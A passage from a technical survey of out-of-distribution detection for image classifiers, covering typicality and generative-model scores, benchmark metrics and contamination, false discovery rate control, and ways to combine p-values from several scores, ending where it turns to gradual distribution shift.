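| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

Typicality does much better than likelihood in the two cases where the unfamiliar images score high, and slightly worse in the other four. Reversing the likelihood would give an AUROC of 0.895 in the first row, better than typicality, but 0.020 when the two datasets swap places. The two-sided test is useful because the designer doesn't know which case will arise.

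The typicality test does worse than chance on CIFAR-10 against CelebA. The paper notes that such failures occur when the likelihoods of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap and those of the unfamiliar inputs are more concentrated, as in the last row of the bell-curve table. The test also gave its most extreme scores to some ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures with plain backgrounds, because their likelihoods were the highest.

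Zhang and colleagues reject the theory behind typicality because the typical set is not the only small set that contains almost all the probability. In the coin example, replacing one sequence of 75 heads in the typical set with the all-heads sequence gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable. Size and probability alone therefore give no reason to call all heads abnormal and the replaced sequence normal.

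They blame errors in the models instead. They assume the two distributions don't overlap, in which case a left-tailed test with a perfect model would reject house numbers. On this view, typicality helps because it corrects for a known kind of model error. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) offers some support for the typical-set explanation, since it finds that even a simple multivariate Gaussian can reproduce the failures, but this doesn't settle whether house numbers really have high density among natural images.

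Zhang and colleagues' account implies that a good enough model would not need the upper threshold, while Nalisnick and colleagues' account implies that even a perfect model would. For current models, both accounts support rejecting suspiciously high likelihoods.

### Scores that give high likelihood a direction

Another approach is to find a score for which one tail is enough. Kim, Shin and Kim, in *Locally Most Powerful Bayesian Test for Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Deep Generative Models*, start from a likelihood ratio, which requires a specific alternative. Their alternative is the same generative model retrained with the test input added to its training data. The score is the resulting increase in the input's log-likelihood, which they approximate without retraining. A large increase suggests that the model had not learned about such inputs, even if their likelihood was already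 high.

Their optimality result assumes a large training set and covers only alternatives close to the original model, so it is much weaker than a guarantee of the highest power against every alternative. In experiments on image benchmarks with Glow and another type of generative model, they report better detection than competing scores achieve.

SITN uses a continuous normalising flow, a generative model that turns random noise into images and can be run backwards to turn an image into noise. If the model is accurate, the 3,072 numbers it produces from a familiar image should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so a single image provides a large sample to test. SITN measures how far the numbers depart from that distribution and how strongly they form repeating patterns. It compares each measurement with those of familiar calibration images and uses the more extreme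 result as an anomaly score.

An image with too high a likelihood can fail this test because its noise has the wrong shape. Across 19 kinds of image corruption, such as blur and snow, SITN averaged an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for likelihood. An inaccurate flow reduces the test's power, but calibration still controls the false-alarm rate. The main failure the paper describes occurs on images with large plain backgrounds, which the flow doesn't turn into proper noise even when the image is familiar.

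*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) presents DISC, a method that doesn't require choosing whether high or low values of each measurement count as anomalous. DISC adds different amounts of noise to an image, then restores it with a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise. It compares the noisy and restored versions in several ways, including pixel error, structure and texture. An algorithm fitted to familiar images combines these measurements into one anomaly score. Unusually high and unusually low measurements can both raise this score.

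DISC assumes that unfamiliar images will differ from familiar ones in at least one of the chosen measurements. With ImageNet as the familiar data, its average AUROC was 0.740, compared with 0.653 for the best classifier-based score in the experiment. With CIFAR-10, its average was 0.826, slightly below the Mahalanobis score's 0.842. DISC needs several runs of the diffusion model for each image, so it takes considerably more computation than a score from one pass through a classifier.

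## How well the test catches anomalous inputs

Calibration sets the false-alarm rate, but the test's power depends on unfamiliar inputs that the designer has not seen. Researchers therefore measure power on stand-ins, usually images from classes the classifier was not trained on. They mostly report AUROC and FPR95, which both summarize the p-values of the unfamiliar inputs.

### Benchmark metrics as properties of the test

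The mean p-value of unfamiliar inputs is the probability that a random familiar input scores lower than a random unfamiliar one. The AUROC is the probability that the familiar input scores higher, so it equals one minus that mean. FPR95, when defined as the share of unfamiliar inputs wrongly accepted, is one minus the test's power at the 5% level. Lee and colleagues state both identities for the case where familiar inputs have uniform p-values, as they do when the score is continuous and its null distribution is known.

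In the bell-curve model, anomalies centred at −3 have a mean p-value of 0.017. The AUROC is one minus this mean, or 0.983. The power of 91% corresponds to an FPR95 of 9%.

The AUROC alone does not determine the power. Suppose one source of unfamiliar inputs has scores with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. In a second source, 52% of the inputs score below every familiar input, and the other 48% have the same score distribution as familiar inputs. Both sources have an AUROC of 0.76, but a test at the 5% level catches 26% of the first and 54% of the second. The AUROC averages the power over all levels, including levels like 50% that nobody would use.

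### Single scores on ImageNet

Dadalto and colleagues compared 14 scores on ResNet-50. The familiar inputs were ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, and the unfamiliar ones came from eight collections from which other researchers had removed ImageNet classes. Three collections are semantically near to ImageNet and five are far from it. SSB-Hard, a near collection, contains the novel classes closest to ImageNet's own in a tree of categories, while Textures, a far one, contains close-ups of patterns.

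The table gives AUROCs for seven of the scores. The last column repeats the average for ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer.

| Score | SSB-Hard | Textures | Three near sets | Five far sets | All eight | All eight, ViT-L-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.696 | 0.984 | 0.802 | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.949 |
| ReAct | 0.750 | 0.916 | 0.808 | 0.913 | 0.874 | 0.959 |
| Energy | 0.721 | 0.884 | 0.783 | 0.890 | 0.850 | 0.956 |
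| Maximum softmax probability | 0.755 | 0.830 | 0.800 | 0.856 | 0.835 | 0.925 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.782 | 0.827 | 0.829 | 0.839 | 0.835 | 0.961 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.643 | 0.976 | 0.757 | 0.880 | 0.834 | 0.934 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.553 | 0.884 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.696 | 0.968 |

Cosine similarity has the best average on ResNet-50, but it does worse than the softmax baseline on SSB-Hard. Most of its advantage comes from the far out-of-distribution sets. The relative Mahalanobis score is the best of the 14 scores on SSB-Hard but middling overall.

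Changing the network matters even more. The ordinary Mahalanobis score ranks last on ResNet-50 and first on the vision transformer. DICE, a score that ignores the less important weights in the final layer, falls from 0.851 on ResNet-50 to 0.763 on the transformer, the lowest result there. A designer who picked a score from the ResNet-50 ranking could therefore get one of the worst scores for a different network.

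Even the near sets contain classes of very different difficulty. Galil and colleagues sorted novel classes into eleven levels of difficulty by the average confidence that a given classifier assigned to their images. They did this for 525 ImageNet classifiers, using the maximum softmax probability as the score, and tested each level on separate images. Detection got worse with each level and was close to chance at the hardest. That level contains the classes on which the score fails most, so its results give little indication of how often a deployed classifier would meet such classes. But such classes do exist. All 525 classifiers labelled more than half of the photographs of Viceroy butterflies as Monarchs, a species that looks almost identical.

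### What the 2026 benchmarks add

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) kept the architecture and training images fixed and varied only the training method. They tested 21 scores on 56 versions of ResNet-50, using eight sets of unfamiliar images that ranged from classes similar to the training classes to handwritten digits and synthetic patterns.

The kind of unfamiliar data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of network and score explained another 21%, far more than either the network or the score explained alone. SCALE, which rescales the network's features before computing the energy, was the most successful score. Its average rank was 5.15 out of 21, so on a typical network about four other scores beat it.

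Many scores, including SCALE and ReAct, worked best or nearly best on the original ResNet-50, the network researchers usually use to develop and compare them. Newer training methods change the feature values that these scores rely on. Average AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to the original network's accuracy and then declined slightly, so a more accurate classifier was not reliably better at detection.

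In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) looked for novel classes within ImageNet. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 validation photographs and left 2,597 without an ImageNet class. Trained annotators examined these using reverse image searches, descriptions from a language model and pictures of the most similar ImageNet classes. They agreed that 655 showed an identifiable object outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". Another 962 showed an ImageNet class, and the annotators could not settle the remaining 980.

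The table gives results for EVA02-L, the most accurate classifier in the comparison, with FPR95 converted to power.

| Unfamiliar images | Power at the 5% level | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | 98.8% | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O | 94.2% | 0.988 |
| NINCO | 83.1% | 0.967 |
| SSB-Hard | 66.9% | 0.927 |
| IN1k-OOD | 51.8% | 0.833 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 35.0% | 0.842 |

Each figure is the best result from 21 scores on that set, so it overstates the performance a designer could expect from one score chosen in advance. The AUROC can also be misleading. In the last two rows, the set with the slightly higher AUROC has much lower power.

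On the older sets, the best results have hardly changed since 2024. Dadalto and colleagues had already reached an AUROC of 0.986 on OpenImage-O and 0.927 on SSB-Hard with the Mahalanobis score on a vision transformer, although they used cleaned versions of these sets. The main change is that the newer benchmark reveals failures that the older ones mostly did not. No score gave any of the eight supervised classifiers a power above 36% on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

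Vision-language models using NegLabel did somewhat better, but only with well-chosen extra names. The usual choice, names unlike those of the known classes, gave an average power of only 25% across eight models. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each known class, and the average rose to 41%. When they supplied the correct names of the novel objects, it reached 86%. The models' features therefore contain most of the necessary information, but anyone deploying a detector would have to guess the right names.

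### How benchmarks mislead

A benchmark's supposedly novel images may include some that show known classes, and when the detector accepts one of these, the benchmark counts it as a missed anomaly. Suppose a 5% test has 90% power against truly novel images, but 10% of the benchmark's novel set shows known classes. The test rejects only 5% of those, so its measured power falls to 81.5%, and the FPR95 rises from 10% to 18.5%.

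*In or Out?* documented this contamination in 2023 and introduced NINCO as a clean alternative. The paper's cleaned samples from 11 popular sets allow a rough check of how much contamination affects the results. EVA02-L has an FPR95 of 12.2% on the combined samples and averages about 23% over the 11 full sets. Part of that gap may come from the different mix of images, since the sets vary greatly in difficulty.

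Detectors can also look better than they are because a score can distinguish the familiar and unfamiliar datasets by camera, cropping or typical background without detecting that an object is new. Lee and colleagues check for this shortcut with empty boxes. They cite an earlier analysis in which VOS, a method that trains object detectors on artificial outliers, lost most of its advantage when the known and unknown objects came from the same dataset.

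Fi-ImageNet-1k avoids this shortcut because both groups of images went through the same collection process. But that process also selected images that people had mistaken for an ImageNet class, and more than half of the novel objects are closely related to the class they were originally labeled as. The low power could come from the missing shortcut, the close resemblance, or both, and the benchmark does not separate these causes.

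Several of the strongest classifiers, including EVA02-L, were trained on ImageNet-21K labels before their final training on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. SSB-Hard takes its novel classes from ImageNet-21K. The final classifier has no outputs for these classes, but its features may still reflect the earlier training on them, so the result may not carry over to objects absent from all of the model's training data.

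A benchmark can also be unfair to one network. ImageNet-O, another popular set, consists of images chosen because ResNet-50 was confidently wrong on them. Galil and colleagues found that every other classifier they tested did better on it than ResNet-50, but this is due more to how the images were chosen than to ResNet-50 itself.

### When anomalies are rare

The share of rejected inputs that are anomalies depends on how common anomalies are, although power and the AUROC do not. Suppose a detector receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are anomalies. A 5% test with 91% power rejects 91 anomalies and 4,995 familiar inputs, so only 1.8% of the rejected inputs are anomalies.

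A stricter level raises this share but catches fewer anomalies. The table uses the bell-curve model, with anomalies centred at −3.

| Level | Anomalies rejected (of 100) | Familiar inputs rejected (of 99,900) | Share of rejections that are anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 75 | 999 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 46 | 100 | 32% |
| 0.01% | 24 | 10 | 70% |

Whether 1.8% is acceptable depends on what happens to a rejected input. If the food app asks the user for another photograph, 5,000 unnecessary requests may be tolerable. The test works well as a filter, since anomalies make up 0.1% of all inputs but less than 0.01% of those that pass. If a specialist has to examine each rejected input, more than 98% of that work would be wasted on normal inputs.

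### Controlling the share of false alarms

Someone who reviews rejected inputs may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for a batch of *m* inputs. It sorts their p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *k* times the target rate divided by *m*. It rejects the inputs with the *k* lowest p-values.

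With 1,000 inputs and a target of 10%, the limit is 0.0001 for the lowest p-value, 0.0002 for the second and 0.002 for the twentieth. If 20 inputs have p-values of 0.002 or less, about two familiar inputs would fall that low by chance, which is 10% of the 20 rejections.

Conformal p-values are not independent, because every input in the batch uses the same calibration set. If the calibration scores are unusually high, all the p-values become smaller together. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate under this dependence, provided the score is continuous and the familiar inputs are independent. The rate is then at most the target multiplied by the share of familiar inputs in the batch. If half of the batch is anomalous, a 10% target gives a rate of at most 5%. They also show that an established correction, which estimates the share of familiar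 inputs and relaxes the limits accordingly, remains valid.

The calibration set has to be large, however. With 1,000 calibration inputs, no p-value can be lower than 1/1,001. In a batch of 1,000 with a 10% target, the procedure must therefore reject at least ten inputs or none at all. If the batch contains a single anomaly, the procedure will almost always reject nothing. Rejecting just one input requires at least 9,999 calibration inputs.

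The procedure also does not make a weak score more powerful. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are anomalies with scores centred at −3 and the null distribution is known exactly, a 10% target leads to about 11 correct rejections and one false one, so about 89 anomalies go undetected.

The guarantee also holds only on average over batches and calibration sets. Song, Jin and Candès (2026) point out in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* that the share of false rejections in one batch can be much higher. The guarantee fails if someone relaxes the target after seeing the results to get more discoveries.

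Their method instead gives an upper limit on the actual share of rejections that are false. With a chosen probability, such as 90%, this limit holds at every threshold simultaneously. If no scores are tied, the ranks of familiar inputs among the calibration inputs have the same distribution for any score and any data, so a computer can simulate them with random numbers. The simulations give a limit on how many familiar inputs could plausibly fall below each threshold. If a threshold rejects 200 inputs and this limit is 40, at most 20% of the rejections are false. The reviewer can try other thresholds without losing the guarantee.

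Anomalies may also cluster, for example when attacks on a computer network happen mainly at certain hours. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) uses such patterns to gain power. The method pairs each new input with a known familiar one and divides both p-values by a weight, which is larger where anomalies seem more common. If the new input is also familiar, each member of the pair is equally likely to have the lower weighted value. The number of pairs in which the known familiar input has the lower value can therefore be used to estimate how many of the flagged inputs are false alarms. If 40 new inputs have the lower value in their pairs and fall below some threshold, and three known familiar inputs do the same, the method estimates the share of false alarms as (1 + 3)/40, or 10%. It needs as many extra familiar inputs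 as there are inputs to test.

In all these procedures, the result for an input depends on the other inputs in its batch, so the same photograph can pass in one batch and fail in another. A system that must respond to each input immediately cannot use these procedures in this form.

### Which familiar inputs the test rejects

A false alarm does less harm if the classifier would have mislabelled the input anyway. How often this happens depends on the score. Krumpl and colleagues compared the scores of correctly labelled, mislabelled and unfamiliar images across their 56 networks. The table gives the AUROC for each pair of groups. The GRAM score uses statistics of the features from many layers.

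| Score | Correctly labelled against unfamiliar | Mislabelled against unfamiliar | Correctly labelled against mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

Misclassified images tend to get low softmax scores, so they make up a large part of the false alarms when the test uses that score. Suppose the classifier is right 76.1% of the time, as ResNet-50 is, and the scores of correctly classified and misclassified images follow two bell curves with equal spread, which the score separates with an AUROC of 0.848. About 86% of the familiar images that a 5% test rejects would then be misclassified. With GRAM, the figure would be about 24%, the same as among all familiar images.

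Krumpl and colleagues count it as a strength that GRAM's score responds only to how unfamiliar an input is, not to whether the classifier mislabels it. This is a weakness for someone who mainly wants to avoid wrong labels. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) take this view in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, arguing that even a perfect OOD detector would keep every familiar input that the classifier mislabels, while an imperfect one also discards correct predictions. In their approach, a system should reject any input it is likely to get wrong, whether familiar, corrupted or from a novel class.

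Each score was evaluated by keeping only the highest-scoring share of the images and measuring the error rate among them, then averaging that error rate over every possible share. The table shows the results for EVA, an ImageNet classifier with 88.8% accuracy. The logit margin is the difference between the two largest logits.

| Score | Familiar images | Familiar images and novel classes | Familiar, corrupted and novel images |
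|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 2.4% | 11.7% | 5.4% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 3.4% | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Maximum logit | 4.6% | 14.9% | 8.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 4.6% | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Energy | 6.9% | 18.1% | 11.8% |
| ViM | 8.3% | 13.4% | 10.7% |

Keeping a random selection of familiar images would give an average error rate of 11.2%. Energy and ViM improve on this much less than the simple margin does. Even among the tenth of familiar images that energy scores highest, the average error rate was 8.1%, compared with 0.2% for the tenth that the margin scores highest.

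The difference varies by task. On wildlife photographs from the same locations as the training data, energy had an average error rate of 29.9% and the softmax score 10.0%. On Amazon reviews, the two were almost equal, at 12.8% and 12.3%. Liang and colleagues fitted the nearest-neighbour and ViM scores to a small sample of familiar inputs instead of the full training set, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

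The nearest-neighbour score did best when about a quarter of the images came from novel classes. The margin has a weakness there, because an unfamiliar input can still have one logit well above the rest. For example, the cat and the bicycle with identical softmax probabilities both have a margin of 3.

Krumpl and colleagues later reported results that support the distinction Liang and colleagues draw. The nearest-neighbour score and GRAM detected unfamiliar images well but were poor at finding the classifier's mistakes on familiar ones. Those mistakes can matter far more when anomalies are rare. If ResNet-50 receives 100,000 photographs, 100 of which show novel classes, it mislabels nearly 24,000 of the familiar ones. Catching all 100 anomalies would barely change the overall error rate, but it could still be worthwhile if mislabelling an anomaly does much more harm than mislabelling a familiar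 image.

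## Combining several scores into one test

The best score depends on the network and on the unfamiliar inputs, which a designer can't see in advance. The designer can therefore compute several scores and combine them.

Averaging the raw scores works badly because they have different scales. A maximum softmax probability lies between 0 and 1, while a Mahalanobis score on 2,048 features may be around −2,000 for a familiar input, so their average would depend almost entirely on the Mahalanobis score. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, point out that the larger score dominates whether or not it is more informative.

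Standardising each score, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, puts the scores on the same scale but doesn't change the shape of their distributions. If a score follows a bell curve, only 0.003% of familiar inputs fall four or more standard deviations below the mean. If it has a long exponential tail at the low end, about 0.7% do. Averaging standardised scores counts a value four standard deviations below the mean as equally strong evidence in both cases.

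A p-value of 0.01 means that 1% of familiar inputs score that low, whichever score is used. Dadalto and colleagues therefore convert each score to a p-value before combining them, which requires no unfamiliar data. With 14 scores on ResNet-50, their best way of combining p-values gave an AUROC of 0.898 over the eight unfamiliar image sets, only slightly above the 0.893 from averaging standardised scores. P-values are more clearly useful for setting the threshold, because their distribution on familiar inputs is known.

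### Four ways to combine p-values

The combined null hypothesis is that every score follows its null distribution. The table gives four statistics for testing it with *k* p-values, *p*₁ to *p*ₖ. Φ⁻¹ converts a p-value into the corresponding point on the standard bell curve (0.05 becomes −1.645), and *p*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest p-value.

| Method | Statistic | Rejects when | Most sensitive to |
|---|---|---|---|
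| Fisher | −2(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₖ) | high | very small p-values, but moderate ones add up |
| Stouffer | [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) + … + Φ⁻¹(*p*ₖ)]/√*k* | low | moderate evidence shared by most scores |
| Tippett | smallest *p*ᵢ | low | one extreme score |
| Simes | smallest value of *k p*₍ᵢ₎/*i* | low | one extreme score, or several fairly low ones |

Suppose an input has p-values of 0.04 and 0.10 under two scores. Fisher's statistic is −2(ln 0.04 + ln 0.10) = 11.04. If the scores are independent, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution on familiar inputs, with 2*k* degrees of freedom for *k* scores. With four degrees of freedom, the probability of a value of at least *x* is e^(−*x*/2) × (1 + *x*/2), which here is 0.004 × 6.52, or 0.026. The combined test therefore rejects at the 3% level, which neither score would do alone.

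The next table compares the combined p-values for several inputs, again assuming independent scores.

| Individual p-values | Fisher | Stouffer | Tippett | Simes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 and 0.10 | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.078 | 0.080 |
| 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.056 | 0.035 | 0.190 | 0.100 |
| 0.001 and 0.80 | 0.007 | 0.056 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 and nine of 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.096 | 0.10 |

Stouffer's method gives the strongest result when both scores are moderately low, but a high p-value can cancel a very low one. Tippett's and Simes's methods do best when only one score is unusual. The last row shows that adding uninformative scores can weaken the evidence from a useful one, especially under Fisher's method.

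Each individual test is left-tailed, but Fisher's statistic is large when the p-values are small, so the merged test is right-tailed. With two independent scores, the merged test at the 5% level rejects any input whose statistic exceeds 9.49. The decision rule in equation 11 of Dadalto and colleagues' paper reverses the inequality, so it would reject the inputs that fit best. Reehorst and Schniter use the sum of the logarithms without the factor of −2, which makes the merged test left-tailed.

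Fisher's method also needs care with p-values of zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If an input scores below every calibration input on just one score, the plain estimate of that p-value is zero. Fisher's statistic becomes infinite, and the test rejects the input whatever its other scores are. With 14 independent scores and 1,000 calibration inputs, this would happen to about 1.4% of familiar inputs. The plus-one formula for conformal p-values prevents this by making the smallest possible p-value 1/1,001, which adds only 13.8 to the statistic.

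### When scores repeat the same evidence

Scores from one network are rarely independent. They tend to be all high for an ordinary photograph of a cat and all low for a badly lit one. Fisher's method, which assumes independence, then counts the same evidence several times.

In the extreme case, a designer enters the same score twice. A p-value of 0.05 then gives a Fisher statistic of 11.98, which corresponds to a combined p-value of 0.0175 under the chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, although the second copy added no information. A test that should have a 5% false-alarm rate would have a rate of 9.3%, or 23% with 14 copies.

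Morton Brown's correction, published in 1975, replaces the chi-squared distribution with a scaled one. It multiplies a chi-squared variable with *d* degrees of freedom by a constant *c*, choosing both to match the mean *M* and variance *V* of Fisher's statistic on familiar inputs:

*c* = *V*/(2*M*) and *d* = 2*M*²/*V*.

For two independent scores, *M* is 4 and *V* is 8, so *c* is 1, *d* is 4 and the correction has no effect. For two copies of one score, *M* is still 4 but *V* is 16, so *c* and *d* are both 2. The statistic of 11.98 then has the correct p-value of 0.05. If the two terms of the statistic have a correlation of 0.5, *V* is 12, and the combined p-value for individual p-values of 0.04 and 0.10 rises from 0.026 to 0.047.

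The correction changes the p-values but not the order of the inputs, so it does not affect the AUROC. It is approximate because a scaled chi-squared distribution can match the mean and variance without matching the upper tail.

Haroush and colleagues avoid the approximation by treating the merged statistic as a new score. They compute it for held-out familiar inputs and compare each new input's value with those, so the null distribution already includes the effect of the correlation. The held-out inputs must be separate from those used for the individual p-values, or the false-alarm rate rises.

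### Combining layers and networks

The p-values can also come from different parts of one network. Haroush and colleagues take the largest value in each channel and convert it to a two-sided p-value. They combine the p-values within each layer by Simes's method, then combine the results across layers by Fisher's method. They tested this on 18 combinations of network, familiar dataset and unfamiliar dataset, using small images. The average power at the 5% level was 96.4%, compared with 64.7% for the best version that used only one layer, near the end of the network.

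Using Fisher's method for the channels and Simes's for the layers lowered the average to 90.1%. This suggests that an unfamiliar image affects only a few channels in each layer but affects many layers. As noted in the paper, the channels may also be too strongly correlated for Fisher's method to work well on them.

The extra layers help much less when the unfamiliar images closely resemble the familiar ones. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the method performed worse than the maximum softmax probability. Early layers respond to basic features that both datasets share, so they mostly add uninformative p-values. Giving the final layer more weight improved these results but made detection worse in other cases.

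Xue and colleagues combine nearest-neighbour scores from several networks. They apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values of a single input and reject the input if the procedure flags at least one of them, which is equivalent to Simes's test. If they instead rejected an input whenever any network's test did, five independent tests at the 5% level would give a false-alarm rate of 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%.

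On ImageNet, the five networks together missed 28.1% of unfamiliar images, compared with 36.5% for the best single network. Most of this gain came from close-ups of textures, where the best network overall missed 38.4% and the combination missed 4.6%. On the two sets of scenes, the combination was about as good as the best single network. The comparison is somewhat optimistic, because four of the networks used the number of neighbours that gave the fewest missed detections. The method also requires running five networks on every input.

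### Guaranteeing the false-alarm rate

Xue and colleagues' proof of their false-alarm rate assumes independent scores, which is unrealistic for networks trained on the same photographs. Magesh and colleagues prove a limit on the false-alarm rate that holds however the scores depend on each other. If the calibration set is large enough, the limit also holds for that particular set with a probability the designer chooses.

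Their test makes the Benjamini–Hochberg limits stricter by dividing them by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k* and by a further factor that allows for an unlucky calibration set. With 11 scores and a further factor of 2, the total divisor is about 6. At the 5% level, one score alone can then trigger a rejection only if its p-value is at most 0.00075. Such a strict limit is hard to justify if the designer can calibrate the merged statistic directly. Reehorst and Schniter do this, with a slightly lower threshold that protects against an unlucky calibration set too. Their method makes no assumption about how the scores depend on each other.

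Magesh and colleagues also give an example in which adding scores removes their power to detect unfamiliar inputs. Suppose two independent scores each follow a standard normal distribution on familiar inputs, and unfamiliar inputs shift the mean of one to −1 and the other to +1. The sum has the same distribution for both kinds of input, so a 5% test on the sum has 5% power, while Simes's test has 17%. If both means shift to −1, the test on the sum has more power than Simes's test, 41% against 32%.

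The experiments used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and combined the energy score with Mahalanobis and GRAM scores from several layers. The table shows the range of power across four unfamiliar datasets at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Detector | ResNet-34 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 73% to 81% | 42% to 97% |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 83% to 91% | 83% to 93% |
| GRAM, summed over layers | 92% to 96% | 80% to 90% |
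| All scores combined | 97% to 98% | 95% to 98% |

The combination was much steadier than any of the three single detectors. But some of the improvement came from using more layers rather than from mixing kinds of score. Combining only the Mahalanobis scores from different layers gave 93% to 96% on DenseNet.

### A likelihood-ratio test

Reehorst and Schniter base their test on an explicit alternative hypothesis. They convert each p-value to *z* = Φ⁻¹(*p*), which follows a standard normal distribution on familiar inputs. They assume that on unfamiliar inputs every *z* has an unknown mean of −ε or lower, for a small positive ε. Their test compares how well the two models fit the observed values, using whichever allowed means fit best in the model for unfamiliar inputs.

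The likelihood-ratio statistic is a sum with one term per score. A *z* below −ε contributes −*z*²/2, and a higher one contributes ε*z* + ε²/2. The paper uses ε = 0.25, so a *z* of −3 contributes −4.5, but a *z* of +3 contributes only +0.78. These two scores would cancel exactly in Stouffer's method, but here their total is low, which counts as evidence that the input is unfamiliar.

In practice this barely improves on the older methods. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, its average AUROC was 0.968, compared with 0.967 for both Fisher and Stouffer. In a harder experiment, which treated each CIFAR-10 class in turn as unfamiliar, it was 0.824, compared with 0.815 for Fisher and 0.818 for Stouffer.

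The formula treats the scores as independent, but accounting for their correlation made detection worse, lowering the first AUROC from 0.968 to 0.931. The scores' shared variation was the most useful for separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and the adjustment gave it less weight. Brown's correction avoids this problem because it doesn't change how the inputs are ranked.

### Average power and bad failures

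The broadest comparison is the ImageNet benchmark of Dadalto and colleagues. On ResNet-50, Fisher's method with Brown's correction reached an average AUROC of 0.898, compared with 0.884 for cosine similarity, the best single score. The table also gives each detector's largest shortfall, which is the furthest its AUROC fell below that of the best single score on any set.

| Detector | Average, ResNet-50 | Largest shortfall, ResNet-50 | Average, ViT-L-16 | Largest shortfall, ViT-L-16 |
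|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher with Brown's correction | 0.898 | 0.027 | 0.961 | 0.023 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.884 | 0.086 | 0.949 | 0.042 |
| ReAct | 0.874 | 0.076 | 0.959 | 0.058 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.968 | 0.012 |

Combining scores here mainly helps avoid bad failures. Fisher's method gains only 0.014 in average AUROC on ResNet-50, and on the vision transformer it is 0.007 below the Mahalanobis score. But on ResNet-50 it ranks in the top four on every set, while each individual score has a shortfall of at least 0.076 on at least one set. Fisher's method also works well on both networks, unlike the Mahalanobis score. Combining scores can also raise average power substantially when the components contain different information, as the experiments with several layers and several networks show.

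A smaller set of scores can do even better, if the designer has suitable unfamiliar data for choosing it. Dadalto and colleagues tried every subset on the benchmark itself, and the best combination of four scores reached an average of 0.914. One of the four was GradNorm, which measures the size of the network's gradients. It ranked second to last on its own but did well on scenes and plants, so it could complement the others.

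However, adding more scores can make detection worse. In the experiment that left out one class at a time, Reehorst and Schniter got an AUROC of 0.845 from four good scores and 0.824 after adding 20 mostly weaker ones. Without unfamiliar data, a designer has no reliable way to tell which scores to leave out. The best four scores for SSB-Hard were all different from the best four for SSB-Easy, whose classes are much less like ImageNet's.

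## Why one input at a time reveals little about gradual shift

Combining scores strengthens the test, but each decision still rests on a single input. Dadalto and colleagues say such a test suits anomalies and not distribution shift, but they don't argue for this. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) also warn in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* that detectors built for single inputs often miss changes in a population. The reasons depend on how the shift grows. The share of anomalies may rise while the other inputs stay the same, as when the food app receives more and more selfies among the photos of meals, or every input may change a little, as when a camera lens slowly fogs.

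### More anomalies, or a small movement of every input

In the bell-curve model, suppose 5% of the inputs are now anomalies with scores centred at −3. The 5% test rejects 91% of them, so it works as an anomaly detector. But of every 1,000 inputs, it rejects about 46 of the 50 anomalies and about 47 of the 950 familiar inputs. The overall rejection rate rises only from 5% to 9.3%, and a rejected input is about as likely to be a false alarm as an anomaly.

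Even knowing for certain that one input is out-of-distribution would not show whether the source has changed. A single uploaded selfie is not enough to tell whether selfies make up one upload in 20 or one in 20,000.

Now suppose there are no anomalies, but every score falls by 0.2. The test rejects only 7.4% of the inputs, although all of them come from the changed source. The table shows how the rejection rate grows with each kind of shift.

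| Share of anomalies | Inputs rejected | Fall in every score | Inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0 | 5.0% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 0.1 | 6.1% |
| 5% | 9.3% | 0.2 | 7.4% |
| 20% | 22% | 0.5 | 12.6% |
| 50% | 48% | 1 | 26% |
| 100% | 91% | 3 | 91% |

A sudden jump to the bottom row would be obvious within a few inputs. A gradual shift can spend months in the upper rows.

The strength of the evidence from one rejection is the probability of a rejection after the shift divided by its probability before. This ratio is 1.9 for the 5% share of anomalies and 1.5 for the fall of 0.2. If an operator put the chance that the source had changed at 1%, one rejection would raise that estimate to 1.8% in the first case and 1.5% in the second, and a pass would hardly change it.

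### The limit set by total variation distance

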